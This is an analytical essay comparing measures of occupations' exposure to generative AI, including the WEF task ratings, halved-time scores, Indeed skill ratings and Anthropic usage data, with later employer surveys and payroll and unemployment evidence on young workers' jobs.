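The Forum goes further and suggests that generative AI "could fuel significant job growth" by making individual workers more productive. On its own, higher productivity reduces employment, because the same output takes fewer hours. The paper cites a study of GitHub's Copilot for a 56% rise in programmers' productivity, but the study found a 56% cut in time. Programmers with Copilot finished a task in about 71 minutes, compared with 161 for those without it. If that held for all their work, the same amount of software would take 56% fewer hours. Employment would then hold steady only if customers wanted about 2.3 times as much software (1/0.44), and would grow only if they wanted more.

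Lower prices can produce some of that demand. If wages are the only cost, the whole saving goes to customers, and each 1% cut in price raises sales by about ε%, then making workers 1 + p times as productive multiplies employment by

(1 + p)^(ε − 1)

Jobs grow if ε is above 1 and shrink if it is below. Many companies have a long list of software they would commission if it were cheaper. But more efficient underwriting won't lead drivers to insure a second car, so demand for underwriters may be much less responsive. Boston Consulting Group's *AI Will Reshape More Jobs Than It Replaces* (2026) includes this distinction in its model, which separately assesses how far demand can expand and whether AI replaces or helps workers.

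Data analysts and AI specialists are among the jobs at the top of the World Economic Forum's chart. The Forum attributes their expected growth to companies' adoption of big data and AI, which about three-quarters or more of those surveyed planned. These companies had more work for such specialists and would have wanted more of them whether or not an LLM could help with the work. The Forum also attributes growth in care and teaching jobs to demand, because it expects the need for these services to keep rising while generative AI can't easily automate them.

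## How later reports and employment data compare with the ratings

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* came out sixteen months after the task ratings and did not reuse them. None of its 46 endnotes cites the 2023 paper. Its chapters on jobs and skills are based on a new survey of 1,043 employers, along with data from companies such as LinkedIn and the job site Indeed.

The Forum used the distinction between automation and augmentation again, but measured it differently. In its survey, employers estimated that people do 47% of work tasks mainly on their own, technology does 22%, and people and technology do 30% together. They expected each share to be about a third by 2030. The Forum counts a rise in technology's share as automation and a rise in shared work as augmentation, so automation accounts for about 82% of the expected fall in work that people do alone. The 2023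 ratings probably show the opposite, with more tasks open to augmentation than to automation. Both results can be right, because the survey covers every kind of technology, including robots, and records what employers expect rather than what LLMs could do. The Forum and Accenture had already used the distinction in their 2022 paper on social jobs.

Employers in insurance and pensions expected automation to account for more than 95% of the fall in human-only work, whereas the 2023 ratings put all of an insurance underwriter's time under augmentation. Insurers also employ many clerks, which may explain some of the difference. Employers in oil and gas expected automation to account for 146% of the fall. The share can exceed 100% only if employers expect technology to take over tasks that people and machines now do together. Those tasks would be augmented first and automated later, a change that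 a rating made at a single moment can't show.

### Employers' later forecasts

In the 2025 report, employers again expected clerical jobs to shrink most. Legal secretaries and graphic designers were just outside the ten fastest-declining roles, for the first time in any edition. Two years earlier, employers had expected graphic designer jobs to grow moderately. The World Economic Forum suggests the change may reflect generative AI's growing ability to do knowledge work. The expected decline in legal secretary jobs would have been hard to predict from the 2023 ratings, in which legal work had the second-lowest exposure of the eight business functions.

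The Forum published the next edition, *The Future of Jobs Report 2027*, on 3 December 2026, after surveying more than 1,500 employers with over 24 million workers in total. Employers expect the largest job losses among cashiers, stock-keeping clerks and administrative assistants. Telemarketers, who ranked third for automation in 2023, are among the fastest-declining roles, as are web developers and software testers. Employers already had low expectations for web developers in 2023. In the new survey, 24% of employers expect to use programming skills less.

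Employers also expect AI to create and displace more jobs than any other trend, with a net gain of 0.4 million by 2032. In the 2025 edition, they expected AI and information processing to create 11 million jobs and displace 9 million. The smaller net gain may not reflect growing pessimism, because the Forum has since redrawn its list of trends. The employers surveyed have changed as well. According to the World Economic Forum, the 2025 survey aimed at companies with at least 500 employees, while the survey behind the 2023 comparison had a minimum of 100.

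### Skills rated by language models

The 2025 report contains one set of AI-generated ratings, but they come from Indeed and cover skills instead of tasks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, rated its theoretical knowledge of more than 2,800 skills, its ability to solve problems with them, and whether they require someone to be physically present. It then rated, on a five-point scale, how far generative AI could substitute for a person using each skill. Indeed Hiring Lab (2025), the company's research arm, matched the skills to the Forum's classification.

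GPT-4o gave no skill the top rating, "very high capacity". The World Economic Forum reports that it rated 69% of skills low or very low and 28.5% moderate, which leaves about 2.5%, or roughly 70 skills, rated high. The Forum concludes that generative AI is more likely to augment people's work than to replace it in most areas. The ratings are weak support for this conclusion, because GPT-4o was rating its own ability, not being tested on it. The count also gives every skill equal weight, regardless of how many hours people spend using it. A secretary may use only a handful of the listed skills, and those could all be among the easiest to replace.

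Hering and Rojas (2025), in *AI at Work Report 2025*, repeated the exercise for Indeed with two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models rated 19 skills, or 0.7%, "very likely" to be fully replaced. Hering and Rojas call this a significant signal of progress. Some of the change could come from the method, because they also used two models instead of one and based their main index on only two of the original four questions.

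The new index puts 40% of skills in a "hybrid" class, where AI does most of the routine work and a person oversees it, as in medical coding and proofreading. Such work would probably count as automation under Accenture's looser definition from early 2023, but could count as augmentation under the Forum's September rule.

### Time saved and actual use

Tyna Eloundou and colleagues avoided this problem in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by asking whether an LLM could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. People and GPT-4 rated O*NET tasks, as in the Forum's study, but the test doesn't depend on whether a person stays involved. In a common version of the measure, a task counts as 1 if an LLM alone would halve the time, and as 0.5 if that would also require software built around the LLM. An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, four of the first kind and two of the second,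 would score (4 + 1)/10, or 0.5.

The two methods agree about much of the economy. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) calculates average exposure for occupational groups from the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Computer and mathematical occupations had the highest average, at 0.741, and construction had the lowest, at 0.069. The Forum also put information technology first among business functions, at 73%.

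Frank and colleagues count legal occupations among the highly exposed, but the Forum gave the legal function 46% and paralegals only 17%. If an LLM drafts a contract in one hour that would take a paralegal three, the task passes the halved-time test. But a lawyer must still approve the contract, and the legal risk could put the task in the Forum's "lower potential" class. The time saved is more useful than that class for estimating how many paralegals a firm needs.

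Neither method shows whether anyone uses an LLM for the task. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes data on which O*NET tasks people use its models for, and on whether Claude does the task for the user (automation) or helps them do it. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) combined this data with the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues into a measure called "observed exposure", which gives more weight to automated uses. They report that this measure fits the US government's employment projections, but that the ratings alone do not. Those projections are also forecasts, so this isn't evidence that jobs have been lost.

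| Measure | What it rates | What it asks | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum and Accenture, 2023 | Tasks | Is there a reason to keep a person? | A person and GPT-4 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks | Would an LLM halve the time? | People and GPT-4 |
| Indeed, 2025 | Skills | Can AI solve problems with the skill, and does it need physical presence? | GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
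| Observed exposure | Tasks | Could an LLM speed up the task, and do people use Claude for it? | Earlier ratings and records of use |

Records of use don't show whether an occupation scores low because AI is no help with its work or because its workers use another company's model. *Who Counts as Exposed?*, an index from November 2026, also combines the halved-time test with Anthropic's data, and dates each version so that readers can recognise an outdated score. It warns employers against treating exposure as a forecast of job losses or using it to justify decisions about individual workers.

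### Jobs for young workers

Employment data can show whether exposed jobs have grown more slowly. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American companies. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, and sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings.

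They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three fifths (0.89/1.10 is about 0.81), compared with a gap of 15% in July 2025. More experienced workers had no comparable gap.

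Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers did not leave those jobs at a higher rate than before. The internal job markets that the Forum recommended in its December 2023 toolkit would not help people whom firms never hired.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data to test whether it matters how people use AI. For each occupation, they measured how much Claude use automates tasks and how much augments the worker, which they call complementary use. When they considered automation, complementary use and overall use together, only automation was associated with significantly lower employment at ages 22–25. Employment growth in that age group was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. This association weakened with age. Complementary use was associated with slightly higher growth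 among workers over 40, by about 2.4 points at ages 41–49.

This is good evidence for the Forum's view that automation and augmentation affect jobs differently. It doesn't show that the Forum classified occupations correctly, because the classification used here came from conversations with Claude, not from the 2023 ratings. It also doesn't show that augmentation creates jobs. With more recent usage data, from September 2025 to April 2026, young people's employment still declines as automation rises, but the relationship between their employment and complementary use is mixed.

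The table compares employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 for workers aged 22–25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms that ADP has covered since 2018. The size of the gap between the two groups depends heavily on how one treats education.

| Differences between occupations that the comparison allows for | Gap in growth (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
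| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and with all three adjustments it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Demand for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But if LLMs are best at the kind of knowledge that degrees teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. These comparisons can't distinguish between the two explanations.

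The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations relative to the American economy, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the study, adds that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the calculation is set up. It presents the gap as a description, not an estimate of what AI caused.

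Other studies find little effect on overall employment. TechInformed reported that Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, and only tentative evidence of slower hiring at ages 22–25. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and total employment. It also cites a study of an online freelance platform, where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. The Forum had rated the closely related work of editors as 72% augmentation. Freelancers don't appear in payroll records of full-time staff, so those records may miss some of the earliest effects.

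### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

Frank and colleagues argue that AI may not be the main cause of the trouble in exposed jobs, because the trouble began months before ChatGPT came out. They used monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad occupation groups. People in exposed occupations typically have a 20–80% lower risk than others. This advantage began to shrink sharply in early 2022, and the risk in exposed jobs levelled off after ChatGPT's launch.

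The timing fits the rise in US interest rates better than ChatGPT's launch. When Frank and colleagues allowed rates to affect exposed occupations differently from others, adding the period after the launch explained almost nothing more. They also examined about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. These gaps also opened before late 2022.

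Unemployment claims are a poor guide to hiring, however. A graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim, so a firm that stops recruiting juniors adds nobody to the count. The payroll data fit this pattern, since hiring fell and departures did not rise. Frank and colleagues turned to LinkedIn partly for this reason, but their record of new jobs there ends in December 2024, while the payroll gap kept widening until June 2026.

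Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed and unexposed jobs were already diverging before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, but reply that by November 2022 exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others, and have since fallen below it. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), they argue that interest rates affect employment in general but are a poor explanation for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. The gap has kept growing long after rates peaked. Interest rates may well have started the decline in exposed jobs, but they don't easily explain why it continued for young workers and not for older ones.

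Using university syllabuses, Frank and colleagues found that graduates whose courses covered more of the material LLMs can handle had shorter job searches after ChatGPT's release. These graduates also had higher starting pay when they entered highly exposed occupations. Employers apparently still valued the ability to do work that LLMs can also do, which points away from LLMs simply replacing workers.

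### Non-routine work in 2026

In the 2023 ratings, non-routine or ill-defined work counted as a reason to keep a person on a task. The Forum put 80% of mathematicians' time under augmentation, so the raters must have seen at least one reason to keep a person on each of the tasks that fill that time. The most likely reason is that the work is non-routine, since research in mathematics seldom needs a live conversation and no law reserves it for people. In 2026 AI systems proved major open theorems, so being non-routine no longer protects a task from automation, at least in mathematics.

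Dropping that question from the scoring rule would remove two of the six scores, one from each rater. Of the 21 score combinations that lead to augmentation, 3 would become automation because only this question received a yes. Of the 42 that lead to lower potential, 22 would become augmentation because only one or two yeses would remain. The Forum hasn't published how many tasks have each combination, but removing a possible barrier can't lower a task's rating. Proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's job, and a higher rating wouldn't show that universities or companies need fewer mathematicians.

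Brynjolfsson and colleagues' distinction between codified and tacit knowledge fits mathematics better. Codified knowledge can be written down and taught from textbooks, while tacit knowledge comes from practice and experience. Young workers' employment has fallen in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment has grown faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. Finding a new proof is far from routine, but most of the knowledge behind it is in print, and other people or a computer can check the result. Junior employees' work is often similar, even when it is difficult.

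Improvements in LLMs have affected the other reasons for keeping a person differently. LLMs can now hold a conversation in real time, so whether a task needs live human contact depends more on what customers will accept than on what the technology can do. Legal requirements don't disappear when models improve. A court may still require a lawyer to sign a document that an LLM can draft, but that doesn't require the firm to employ paralegals, since one lawyer can sign many documents whether or not paralegals worked on them.
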